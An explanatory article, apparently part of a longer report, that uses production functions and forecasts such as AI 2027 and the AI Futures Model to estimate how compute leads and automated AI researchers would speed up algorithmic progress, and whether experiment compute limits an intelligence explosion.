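A project that divides its chips between running copies of its AI and running experiments needs to know how much each would speed up its research. Economists answer such questions with a production function, a formula that relates a firm's inputs to its output. Here the output is the speed of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labour (human or automated) and compute for experiments.

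The formula also gives the compute elasticity of research speed, which converts a compute lead into a speed lead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more compute makes research about half a per cent faster. For larger differences, the speed ratio is the compute ratio raised to the power of the elasticity, so four times the compute gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the speed.

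### The formula

The simplest production function raises research labour and experiment compute each to a power and multiplies the results. Economists call it a Cobb-Douglas function. If both powers are 0.5, quadrupling either input doubles research speed, and quadrupling both makes research four times as fast. In this formula, more labour always speeds up research, however few chips the laboratory has.

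Research has two further features that a formula for factories can leave out. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and they find the easy ideas first. The research organisation Forethought allows for both in its model of an intelligence explosion, which it describes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). With some letters changed, the formula is:

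g = a × L^α × E^(1−α) × A^(−β), where L = v × N^λ

- g is the speed of algorithmic progress, measured as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.
- L is research labour. It depends on N, the number of researchers (people or copies), and v, the speed at which each one works.
- E is experiment compute.
- A is the level that algorithmic efficiency has already reached.
- a is a constant that sets the units.
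- α (alpha) is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. Experiments get the remaining weight, 1−α, so doubling both L and E doubles the speed.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty for parallel work. A value of 1 would mean no penalty.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. At these values, ten times as many researchers do about four times as much work, because 10^0.6 is about 4. Researchers who are ten times faster do ten times as much work, because the penalty applies to the number of researchers, N, and not to their speed, v. If labour and experiments stay the same, research slows to half its original speed by the time algorithms are 16 times as efficient.

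### What a fifth of the compute costs

Take two projects with the same algorithms and equally good staff, one with five times the chips of the other. If people do all the research, chips affect research speed only through experiments. Every other term is the same for both projects and cancels, which leaves:

speed ratio = 5^(1−α) = 5^0.5 = 2.2

The laggard would need about 15 times as many researchers to make up the difference by hiring, because the formula reduces the effect of extra researchers twice, once for parallel work and once for labour's weight. Hiring can offset a smaller compute gap much more easily. The AI Futures Project dismissed a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times in comparison with the gains from automated research, but the advantage does matter among human researchers. At Forethought's values, two to four times the staff makes research 1.2 to 1.5 times faster,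 while the American leader's 1.5 to 2 times as much compute makes it 1.2 to 1.4 times faster, so the two advantages roughly cancel.

They stop cancelling once software does the research. A laggard with a fifth of the chips then runs a fifth as many copies as well as a fifth of the experiments, and its extra human staff count for little. If both projects divide their chips in the same way and run their copies at the same speed, the ratio becomes:

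speed ratio = 5^(1−α) × 5^(λ×α) = 2.2 × 1.6 = 3.6

Automation raises the compute elasticity of research speed from 1−α to 1−α+λα, or from 0.5 to 0.8. The increase follows from a general rule that Cunningham and colleagues apply to feedback loops, which is to multiply the elasticities along each path from cause to effect and then add the results. Chips affect research speed through experiments, with an elasticity of 0.5. Automation adds a second path, through copies and then labour, with an elasticity of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. A laboratory whose agents do only part of a researcher's job, as in 2026, lies somewhere between no automation and full automation.

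A comment on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI forecasters write, gives a similar estimate. The commenter expects that a fivefold cut in compute, with the same human researchers, would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. For fully automated research, the commenter uses a harsher penalty for parallel work (0.5 instead of 0.6), which gives an elasticity of 0.75 and a slowdown of 3.3 times. The commenter then rounds this up to 3.5 times, an elasticity of about 0.78, because experiments probably matter more when labour is plentiful and a shortage of chips might also make the AI copies slower or less capable. The slowdown could be smaller if research depended mainly on data from the outside world, but the commenter notes that a project with more chips would probably gather such data faster too.

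Compute can speed up research by running automated researchers or by running experiments, and not every model includes both paths. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts only the chips that run automated researchers as compute, though it notes that experiment compute could also limit progress. Forethought holds compute constant to test whether better software alone can make progress accelerate. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two older models, one by Tom Davidson and one by Epoch AI, that include both experiment compute and the compute used for automation. Anyone using an exponent from one of these models to compare two projects has to check which paths it covers.

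The main equation in Forethought's paper applies the penalty for parallel work to all research effort, including experiments, while a later calculation applies it only to labour, as the formula above does. The two versions are equivalent for Forethought's purpose because compute never changes, but they give quite different results when comparing two projects with different amounts of compute. If the penalty covers experiments too, the compute elasticity is 0.3 with human researchers and 0.6 with automated ones, and a fivefold compute lead makes automated research only 2.6 times faster instead of 3.6.

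The narrower penalty is easier to defend because experiments can run side by side without interfering, whereas researchers can lose hours explaining their work to each other. But when thousands of experiments run at once, some will test nearly the same idea, especially if copies of one model chose them all. The elasticity for automated research therefore probably lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows the resulting speed ratios, with the LessWrong estimate as the high case.

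| Leader's compute ÷ laggard's | Human researchers (elasticity 0.5) | Automated researchers, penalty on experiments too (0.6) | Automated researchers, LessWrong estimate (0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

The first two rows are closer to the race in *AI 2027* than the last row, which gets the most attention. In that scenario, the American leader has at most twice the compute of a merged Chinese project. In those two rows, automation raises the leader's speed advantage by about a fifth at most. A leader with 1.7 times the laggard's pace still has a substantial advantage, but it is far smaller than the fivefold gap in national chip totals.

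### Does being ahead make the leader faster?

The table compares projects with equally good algorithms. A project that is already ahead has better algorithms, which speed it up by letting it do more automated research on the same chips. But it has also used up more of the easy ideas, which slows it down.

Forethought assumes that automated labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. If the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient as the laggard's, the leader has twice the labour, which makes its research 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. But new ideas are harder to find at the leader's level, which slows its research by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19. Overall, the leader's research is between 3 and 4 per cent faster.

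At Forethought's median values, nearly all of the leader's extra speed comes from its chips rather than its better algorithms. This result is fragile because the algorithms' contribution is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Whether better algorithms speed up further progress depends on the ratio of λα to β, which is 1.2 in the median case, but Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6. If labour's value stays at 0.3 and both developers have equal chips, a leader whose algorithms are twice as efficient would be 27 per cent slower than the laggard at the bottom of that range and 16 per cent faster at the top.

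### If labour cannot replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas formula has a built-in assumption about how well labour can stand in for experiments. A project with few chips can always make up for them with enough labour, for instance by designing each experiment more carefully. A more general formula lets the forecaster choose how far this goes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (economists abbreviate it to CES). It replaces the two multiplied inputs, L^α × E^(1−α), with:

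F = (γ × E^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is combined research effort, and γ (gamma) is the weight of experiments, corresponding to 1−α. The elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma), and ρ (rho) is only shorthand. When σ is above 1, labour and experiments are substitutes, so a project with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens in a bakery. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

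The effect of adding labour depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. With one unit of each and equal weights, research effort is 1. If labour then rises a hundredfold while experiment compute stays fixed, research effort rises 30-fold when σ is 2, tenfold when σ is 1, and not quite twofold when σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, research effort stays below 2 however much labour is added.

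The value of σ has the opposite effect on the leader's advantage, which grows as σ falls. If a project gets five times the chips after the hundredfold increase in labour, it has five times the experiments and five times the copies, with the penalty of 0.6 on the copies. Its research then goes 2.8 times faster if σ is 2, 3.6 times faster if σ is 1, and almost exactly five times faster if σ is 0.5. In the last case, labour is so plentiful that only experiments limit the research.

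As labour becomes more abundant, the compute elasticity moves towards 1 if labour and compute are complements and towards λ if they are substitutes. Automation therefore sets a minimum for the elasticity. If human researchers are good substitutes for compute, extra chips could add almost nothing to research speed, but once chips also supply the labour, a fivefold compute lead makes research at least 5^0.6, or 2.6, times as fast. Estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, so they do not settle whether the elasticity moves towards 1 or λ.

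Dean's allocation for late 2027 gives 6 per cent of the leader's compute to automated researchers and 35 per cent to experiments. This split makes sense only if the two inputs are complements or the penalty for parallel work is very steep. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with Forethought's values, moving another 6 per cent of the leader's compute from experiments to automated researchers would double the number of researchers and speed up research by 23 per cent, while the lost experiments would slow it by 9 per cent, for a net gain of 12 per cent. The best split would give automated researchers three-eighths of the compute that the two uses share, compared with about a seventh in Dean's allocation.

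### How forecasters choose the exponents

Forecasters rely on indirect evidence to estimate how much research speed depends on experiments, because no laboratory has published a test in which it gave similar teams different amounts of compute and timed their progress. The estimates vary widely with the kind of evidence used.

One way to estimate how much research speed depends on experiment compute is to ask researchers. According to Forethought, researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. Taken literally, this means they would keep 60 per cent of their speed, which implies an exponent of 0.22 on experiment compute. The forecast itself implies a larger exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that making every researcher 30 times faster speeds up research sevenfold, which implies an exponent of 0.57 on labour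 and leaves 0.43 for experiments. At 0.43, a project with a tenth of the compute keeps 37 per cent of its speed. Forethought may have meant that progress would slow to 40 per cent of its former speed, which would roughly match this figure. A laggard with a fifth of the compute and human researchers would be 1.4 times slower on the literal reading and 2 times slower on the other.

Even with clearer wording, the question is hard to answer. A team that suddenly lost nine-tenths of its chips would have to abandon half-finished work, while a team that had always had a tenth as many would have developed methods suited to fewer chips. The second case is the right one for comparing projects, but researchers at a laboratory with many chips haven't experienced it. The forecasts describe a situation even further from their experience, with hundreds of thousands of AI colleagues working around the clock.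 In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

Another method is to ask which of two improvements a laboratory would rather have. In a LessWrong thread, *Archimedes's Shortform* (Archimedes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that AI companies would be roughly indifferent between doubling their compute and making their staff work 1.6 times as fast, though he also found 1.35 times plausible. If the two exponents add up to 1, indifference at 1.6 means that 1.6^α = 2^(1−α), which gives exponents of 0.60 for labour and 0.40 for experiments. At 1.35, the exponent for experiments falls to 0.30.

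This method uses changes small enough to imagine, and it avoids the penalty for parallel work by considering faster staff instead of more staff. But Greenblatt was guessing what companies would choose, and no company had faced the choice. In the same thread he said that compute growth had probably contributed more to recent algorithmic progress than staff growth. Another user pointed out that compute had also grown more than staff, so this did not show that a company with twice the chips would beat one with twice the researchers. Greenblatt agreed that labour was probably somewhat more important, but maintained that parallel work suits chips much better than employees.

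A company's budget is harder evidence, because the company actually spent the money. If research speed follows a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute, a firm that spends efficiently divides its budget between them in proportion to their exponents. If it spent less than that on compute, it could speed up its research by moving money there from salaries. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, and takes this as a sign that OpenAI implicitly agrees with its estimate that a thousandfold larger talent pool would speed up research 25-fold.

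OpenAI's budget also implies that compute matters more than labour, but it implies a much lower exponent on labour. Spending six dollars on compute for every dollar on labour would mean exponents of 0.86 for compute and 0.14 for labour. With a labour exponent of 0.14, a thousandfold increase in talent would make research 2.7 times faster. Either the true exponent on labour is much higher than the budget suggests, or the 25-fold estimate is far too high.

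The first explanation is more likely, because most of that compute goes to customers and training runs. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, which would put the compute exponent at 0.59. But spending more on salaries adds people, who get in each other's way, rather than making existing people faster. Adjusting for this with a λ of 0.6 lowers the exponent to 0.46. A forecaster can therefore get 0.86 or 0.46 from the same company's accounts, depending on what they count.

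The method also works only if a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it likes at a steady price. But good researchers are scarce, new ones take up their managers' time, and companies pay many of them in shares that may later be worth far more than expected. Laboratories also get chips through deals with investors and order them years ahead. If hiring is difficult, a laboratory spends less on staff than they are worth to it, so its budget makes compute look more important than it is.

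Budgets also measure only the value of a little more of each input at today's mix. If σ is not 1, the exponents change as the mix changes, and automation would change the mix more than anything in the history of these companies. Cunningham and colleagues still list the division of research spending between staff, data, experiments and running models among the biggest unknowns that laboratories could help resolve. If laboratories published how much they pay to run their own agents, forecasters could repeat the calculation for a mix closer to the one they want to forecast.

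Forecasters also have to infer β from the past. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's finding that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. It then makes five adjustments, including for techniques that improve a model after its main training and for the lack of new hardware in its scenario. These raise the figure to 4 and then lower it to 1.2, and Forethought calculates β from that and the other two exponents. It uses such a wide range because the adjustments are rough judgements that change the figure a lot.

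### Which exponent matters most after automation

While people do the research, the disagreement over α has a large effect on the leader's speed advantage. With the lowest and highest exponents for experiments above, 0.22 and 0.86, a fivefold compute lead makes the leader 1.4 and 4 times as fast, respectively. After full automation, with λ at 0.6, the same exponents give 3 and 4.6 times. The range narrows because a lower α makes chips matter less for experiments but more for labour, which cancels most of the disagreement. For a twofold compute lead, the range narrows from 1.2–1.8 times to 1.6–1.9 times.

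After automation, the penalty for parallel work becomes the more important number. With equal weights for labour and experiments, a λ of 0.3 gives a compute elasticity of 0.65, and a λ of 0.9 gives 0.95. The LessWrong comment uses 0.5 and Forethought 0.6, and both treat the penalty much as they would for a human workforce. Copies of one model could do better than people because they can read each other's full notes and don't need to compete for credit, or worse because they are likely to have the same ideas. A laboratory could measure the penalty for copies today by giving the same research problems to ten agents and then to a thousand, with the same experiment compute each time, and comparing how long they take.

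## How much automation speeds up AI research

A compute lead makes one project faster than another, but the gap it opens also depends on how fast both are going. For example, a leader might do research 1.7 times as fast as its rival. If automation lets the leader do ten years' worth of ordinary research in one year, the rival does about six years' worth, and the leader gains about four. If the leader does only eighteen months' worth in that year, it gains about seven months. Forecasters therefore need the progress multiplier, which is the number of weeks of research without AI that match one week with it.

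### Four milestones and their multipliers

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a research-speed multiplier for each of four kinds of AI. The superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research, with 30 fast agents for every human researcher. The superhuman AI researcher does the best researcher's whole job, with as many agents as the superhuman coder and at the same speed. The superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence is better than the best professionals by a similar margin in every kind of mental work.

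For each step, the two forecasters also estimate how long the company's human staff would take to reach the next milestone without AI help or extra chips. The table gives their median estimates.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4 months |
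| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

If AI made research a constant 25 times faster, nineteen years of human research would take nine months. The forecast is shorter because the speedup climbs towards 250 as the work proceeds.

The uncertainty around the medians is very large. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They also asked professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, who expected the first step to take about seven months and the second a year.

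The multiplier reflects a project's AIs but not its chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate every company's multiplier as if that company had the leading company's staff and compute. A lagging company with a multiplier of 10 and half the leader's chips therefore does research more slowly than its multiplier suggests.

### How coding 100 times faster makes research five times faster

By definition, the superhuman coder speeds up coding by a factor of 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this to about 100, because there are many more copies than human programmers and every copy is as good as the best of them. Researchers also wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and the superhuman coder does little to shorten these steps. If coding took half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

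Their estimate is higher than two because cheap coding also lets a laboratory get more out of the same chips. They guess at five effects:

- The laboratory can give its most urgent project all the chips for a while (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Teams find ways to test ideas with smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- Agents check experiments for bugs beforehand and stop failing ones early, which wastes less compute (1.2 to 2 times).
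- Each experiment can test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Copies of one model share blind spots, which slows research slightly (0.8 to 1 times).

The first effect is the largest. Suppose a team has a fifth of the laboratory's chips. Giving it all the chips today would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because they would sit idle while people wrote the next experiment. If writing an experiment took almost no time, the same increase would make the team about five times faster.

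The product of the five guesses is 5.8, with a 90 per cent range of 3.4 to 10, and the forecasters settle on 5. The product does not include the factor of 100, because once coding is nearly instant, speeding it up further adds almost nothing. The rest of the gain depends on how well the laboratory uses its chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland point out a weakness in their method. When they apply it to the superhuman AI researcher, it gives a multiplier of 417, which they reject because it "feels too high". They use surveys for that milestone instead, but keep the list of effects for the coder. The coder's multiplier of 5 may also be too high, since it also comes from multiplying separate guesses, though fewer of them. However, they leave out any help the coder would give in choosing experiments, which would raise the multiplier.

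### How a thousandfold workforce makes research 25 times faster

The AI Futures Project assumes that superhuman AI researchers would be 30 times as numerous as human researchers and work 30 times as fast, which makes about 900 times as much labour. It estimates that this roughly thousandfold increase in the talent pool would speed up AI research 25-fold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland build the figure up in steps, first imagining that every researcher works 30 times faster with the same chips. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, which they estimate would cut progress per hour to about 22 per cent of its previous level. Research would therefore go about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22).

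The 22 per cent comes from a poll that asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60 per cent of their current speed, with answers ranging from 20 to 100 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that work at the leading laboratories depends more on compute, so they lowered the figure to 40 per cent before extrapolating to a thirtieth of the compute. This clears up the "40 per cent" in Forethought's account, since the poll found that research would be 40 per cent slower, while the forecasters assumed that it would slow to 40 per cent of its current speed. With the poll's own median, the first step would give 14 instead of 7, and the final multiplier would be around 50.

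The forecasters estimate that having 30 times as many researchers triples the speed again. Extra researchers can watch experiments as they run, plan each one more carefully, and pursue the kinds of research that need few chips. The tripling comes from the forecasters' own brainstorming, and their range is 1.5 to 6 times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then estimate the gain from making every researcher as good as the company's best. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone matched the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Because a real company already has some people above the median, they count only the square root of this gain, 2.5. They then cut the total by about half because the copies think alike. The result is a speedup of 26 times, with a 90 per cent range of 8 to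 139.

In this calculation, the extra speed and numbers alone make research 21 times faster. The gain from better researchers largely offsets the loss from having so many similar ones.

A second method gives almost the same answer. In March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster overall AI progress would be with 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times faster. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the average, because only about half of AI progress comes from algorithms, and multiply by 2.5 to account for skill, which gives about 24. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which appears to describe the same interviews, gives a range of 2 to 20 times and reports that the researchers expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck.

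Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two routes agreed. Part of the agreement is automatic, because both use the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Without it, each route gives about 10. The answers to two different questions therefore still match, though only six people answered one question and five answered the other.

Another way to test such answers is to imagine a company with fewer researchers and less time than today's laboratories but the same total compute. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that anyone who expects such a company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. Someone who thinks the slow company would do nearly as well should expect little from automation. The comparison is useful because people have seen small, slow research groups but not a workforce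 900 times the usual size.

### Multipliers beyond the best human

The last two multipliers extrapolate from the survey of eight friends to AIs better than any human researcher. The friends attributed a factor of 3.25 of their 6.25 multiplier to research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat taste as what still matters once coding is abundant. Two such steps make research about ten times faster (3.25 × 3.25 = 10.6), which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

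They estimate that superintelligence is about 1.25 more jumps of the same size away. Applied directly, that would raise the multiplier 18-fold, to about 4,400. They lower the increase to 8-fold to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

The argument depends on research taste continuing to improve far beyond that of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it can, because they see no levelling off among top researchers and no reason for the human range to end at the limits of intelligence. They estimate that AIs could eventually choose experiments at least a thousand times as well as the best human. The difference between a median and an excellent researcher is weak evidence for this, because it may largely reflect how well each avoids bad experiments, and a researcher who already avoids them all has less left to gain.

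### The AI Futures Model

The same forecasters replaced this method in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new model, which uses one set of formulas for the whole path from the present to superintelligence and adds growth in compute. The model divides this path into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding, ending with the automated coder, an AI that could replace a project's whole coding staff and match what they would achieve without AI, using 5 per cent of the project's compute. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder, which has to match a workforce sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters extend the trend in "time horizon", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete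 at a given success rate. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.

In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until AI matches the best human researcher at setting directions and learning from experiments, and human researchers are no longer needed. The length of this stage depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much a shortage of experiment compute slows the project.

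In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Its research taste improves as it becomes more capable, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, and the result is an intelligence explosion. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In the older forecast, each doubling took about 30 per cent less time than the last. Doublings still get faster in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations.

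Better coding alone cannot produce this pattern. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour in the new model speeds up research by roughly 15 times at most. Research taste has a higher ceiling in the model because it multiplies the value of each experiment. A project with five times better taste learns five times as much from the same chips, so a laggard could offset a shortage of chips with better taste but not with more programmers.

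### Why the newer model expects less help before full automation

With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the older model to December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of this delay to slower expected growth in chips and staff, about one to changed estimates, mostly about time horizons, and about one to counting experiment compute, which the older model left out. The other two years come from expecting AI assistance to help less before coding is fully automated.

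Part of the reduction corrects a mistake about what a multiplier means. The older model assumed that if AI doubles research productivity, algorithms improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasts. But the multiplier compares research with and without AI at one moment, when the remaining ideas are equally hard either way. The faster project uses up its easy ideas sooner, which slows it down again. On AXRP, Lifland gives the extreme example of an AI that multiplies research productivity a million times when almost nothing is left to discover. It would make very little progress, although the same AI would transform research if it arrived today.

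Suppose a laboratory's research effort triples every year, which is just enough to keep its algorithms improving at a steady rate. AI then doubles that effort once, and the effort keeps tripling every year from the higher level. The laboratory now reaches each level of effort about seven and a half months earlier than it would have without AI. Its algorithms improve faster at first, but in the long run they return to the old rate and stay about seven and a half months ahead of their old path. To improve them twice as fast permanently, the laboratory would have to increase its effort ninefold every year instead of threefold.

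The older model also overestimated the speed-up from AIs that had only partly automated coding. It assigned an AI halfway to the superhuman coder half of that coder's speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so if the superhuman coder's multiplier was 5, the halfway AI's was about 2.2. About half of the difference between the models on this point came from a programming error, and the other half from the newer model's more cautious rule.

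The two forecasters published the new model in December 2025 and adjusted its results by judgement. Lifland put the automated coder in mid-2032, and Kokotajlo put it in 2030, with a superhuman AI researcher a year later. Kokotajlo also wrote that he did not expect any single company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*. A correction on 8 January 2026 moved the model's date for the superhuman coder back slightly and lengthened the time from there to superintelligence. By August 2026 Lifland thought METR's set of tasks was close to exhausted, so the model was losing the trend it relies on most.

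### What the laboratories and METR have measured

In *AI 2027*, AI assistance makes algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster by early 2026. Several organisations have since published figures that might help check this. Cunningham and colleagues collect many of them, and the table shows these alongside the laboratories' own counts of how much research their agents do.

| What it counts | Who produced it | Result |
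|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain from AI | METR, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic researchers' and engineers' own estimates of the same | Anthropic, April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, 2024 to spring 2026 | Up about 8 times |
| Share of research compute used to run coding models internally | OpenAI, six months to July 2026 | Up 100 times |
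| Share of research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic, August 2026 | 26 per cent |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours that agents complete | OpenAI, October 2026 | 35 per cent |

None of these figures measures the speed of algorithmic progress. Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its main programs. An engineer with AI may merge a tool for displaying results that nobody would have bothered to write before, which raises the amount of merged code without testing a new idea. Even useful code speeds up research only until experiments fill the available chips. If a hundredfold gain in coding speed gives a multiplier of 5, an eightfold rise in the amount of code should give much less.

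OpenAI's hundredfold rise measures an input. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The rise does show that researchers found the agents worth a growing part of a scarce resource.

The share of work that Claude leads measures who directs the work rather than how fast it gets done. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its research to AI and move no faster if the other three-quarters took as long as before. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. At that point, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. Such a system saves researchers time on the tasks it completes but takes up their time when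 they have to check or fix its work.

People's own estimates come closest to measuring a multiplier, but they tend to be too high. In 2025 METR ran a controlled study in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. Cunningham and colleagues report that the tools of early 2025 made the developers slower, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites the same research for its finding that people consistently overestimate how much AI helps them. Models have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But people may well still overestimate, which is a reason to doubt the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

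Repeating the study has become difficult. AXRP interviewer Daniel Filan says METR can no longer measure the gain from AI properly because hardly anyone will agree to work without it. The people who refuse are probably those who benefit most, so a study of the remaining volunteers would understate the effect. Lifland had hoped to base a future version of his model on such studies.

Tests of AI on research problems don't rely on volunteers, but Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover software engineering, few cover the choice of research ideas, and a good score may not predict performance in a real workplace. The evidence on research taste is limited but favourable. They cite a 2025 experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Anthropic compared the research decisions of its Claude models with those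 of its staff, and found that Claude Mythos Preview, its model of April 2026, made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Choosing well between given options is only part of taste, and is easier than coming up with the options.

The speedup also depends on which work AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, for example in making a model run faster on the same chips. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to zero, total efficiency only doubles, because the other process still needs as much compute as before. The laboratory would progress quickly for a while and then return to its old pace. Similarly, a project whose chips already run at half their possible speed can at most double that speed by using them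 better.

A direct measure of the speedup would be how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. The compute needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If automation were greatly speeding up research, the compute needed for a given capability should fall faster at the frontier, but outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories among the biggest unknowns.

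### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures in a three-step calculation to test whether AI progress could now accelerate with no growth in staff or chips.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, laboratories have therefore had to increase their effort as fast as efficiency grew.
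2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. One more point on the index takes about 15 per cent more effective compute.
3. A gain of one point through better algorithms therefore takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, and keeping up the pace afterwards takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If the improved model supplies that much extra effort, progress can continue without more people or chips. If it supplies more, progress accelerates.

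They then estimate how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's staff is correct, each of the 16 points raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

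The true figure is probably below 9 per cent. At METR's upper estimate of a twofold gain, each point adds about 4 per cent. Research effort also rises less than proportionally with staff productivity, because experiments still need chips. If labour and experiments are weighted equally, making staff four times as productive only doubles the speed of research.

Below the threshold, AI still makes research faster, but each gain leads to a smaller one unless staff or chips keep growing. A leader in this position would continue to depend on buying more compute to keep up its pace.

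The threshold is uncertain. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all the later stages are included. On that estimate, if research effort still triples, each increase in effort yields about twice as much progress as they assume, and the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but METR's twofold figure would not. However, the rapid growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents means that research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, so each increase yields less progress, which raises the threshold.

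An average over 16 points also hides any change in the value of a point. Cunningham and colleagues think this value is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They suggest measuring it with trials in which researchers work with models of different ability. Such trials would also avoid METR's difficulty in finding people willing to work without AI, because they would compare an older model with a newer one.

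## Whether experiments limit automated research

Research-speed multipliers in the hundreds depend on a large number of automated researchers getting far more out of chips that a few thousand people already keep busy. The main objection is that they cannot, because testing an idea for improving AI means training a model with it and checking the result, and training takes chips. Once all the chips are in use, additional researchers have to wait to run their experiments.

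Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on *AI 2027*, explains why researchers can't skip experiments. Laboratories have more ideas than they can try, and nobody can reliably predict which ones will work. Each trial requires writing code, training a model, and evaluating it. AI can take over the coding and evaluation, but the training still has to run on chips.

Suppose a research project takes ten days. People spend six days planning, coding and analysing, and chips spend four training the test model. Automated researchers who work 30 times as fast would cut the six days to about five hours. The project would then take 4.2 days, making it 2.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, even researchers of unlimited speed could make it only 2.5 times as fast, because training would still take four days.

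The same law applies to any task that AI cannot do. If people still do 1 per cent of the work at human speed, research can never go more than 100 times faster. That limit disappears once AI does the whole job, as the later milestones in the forecasts assume, but the limit from chips remains.

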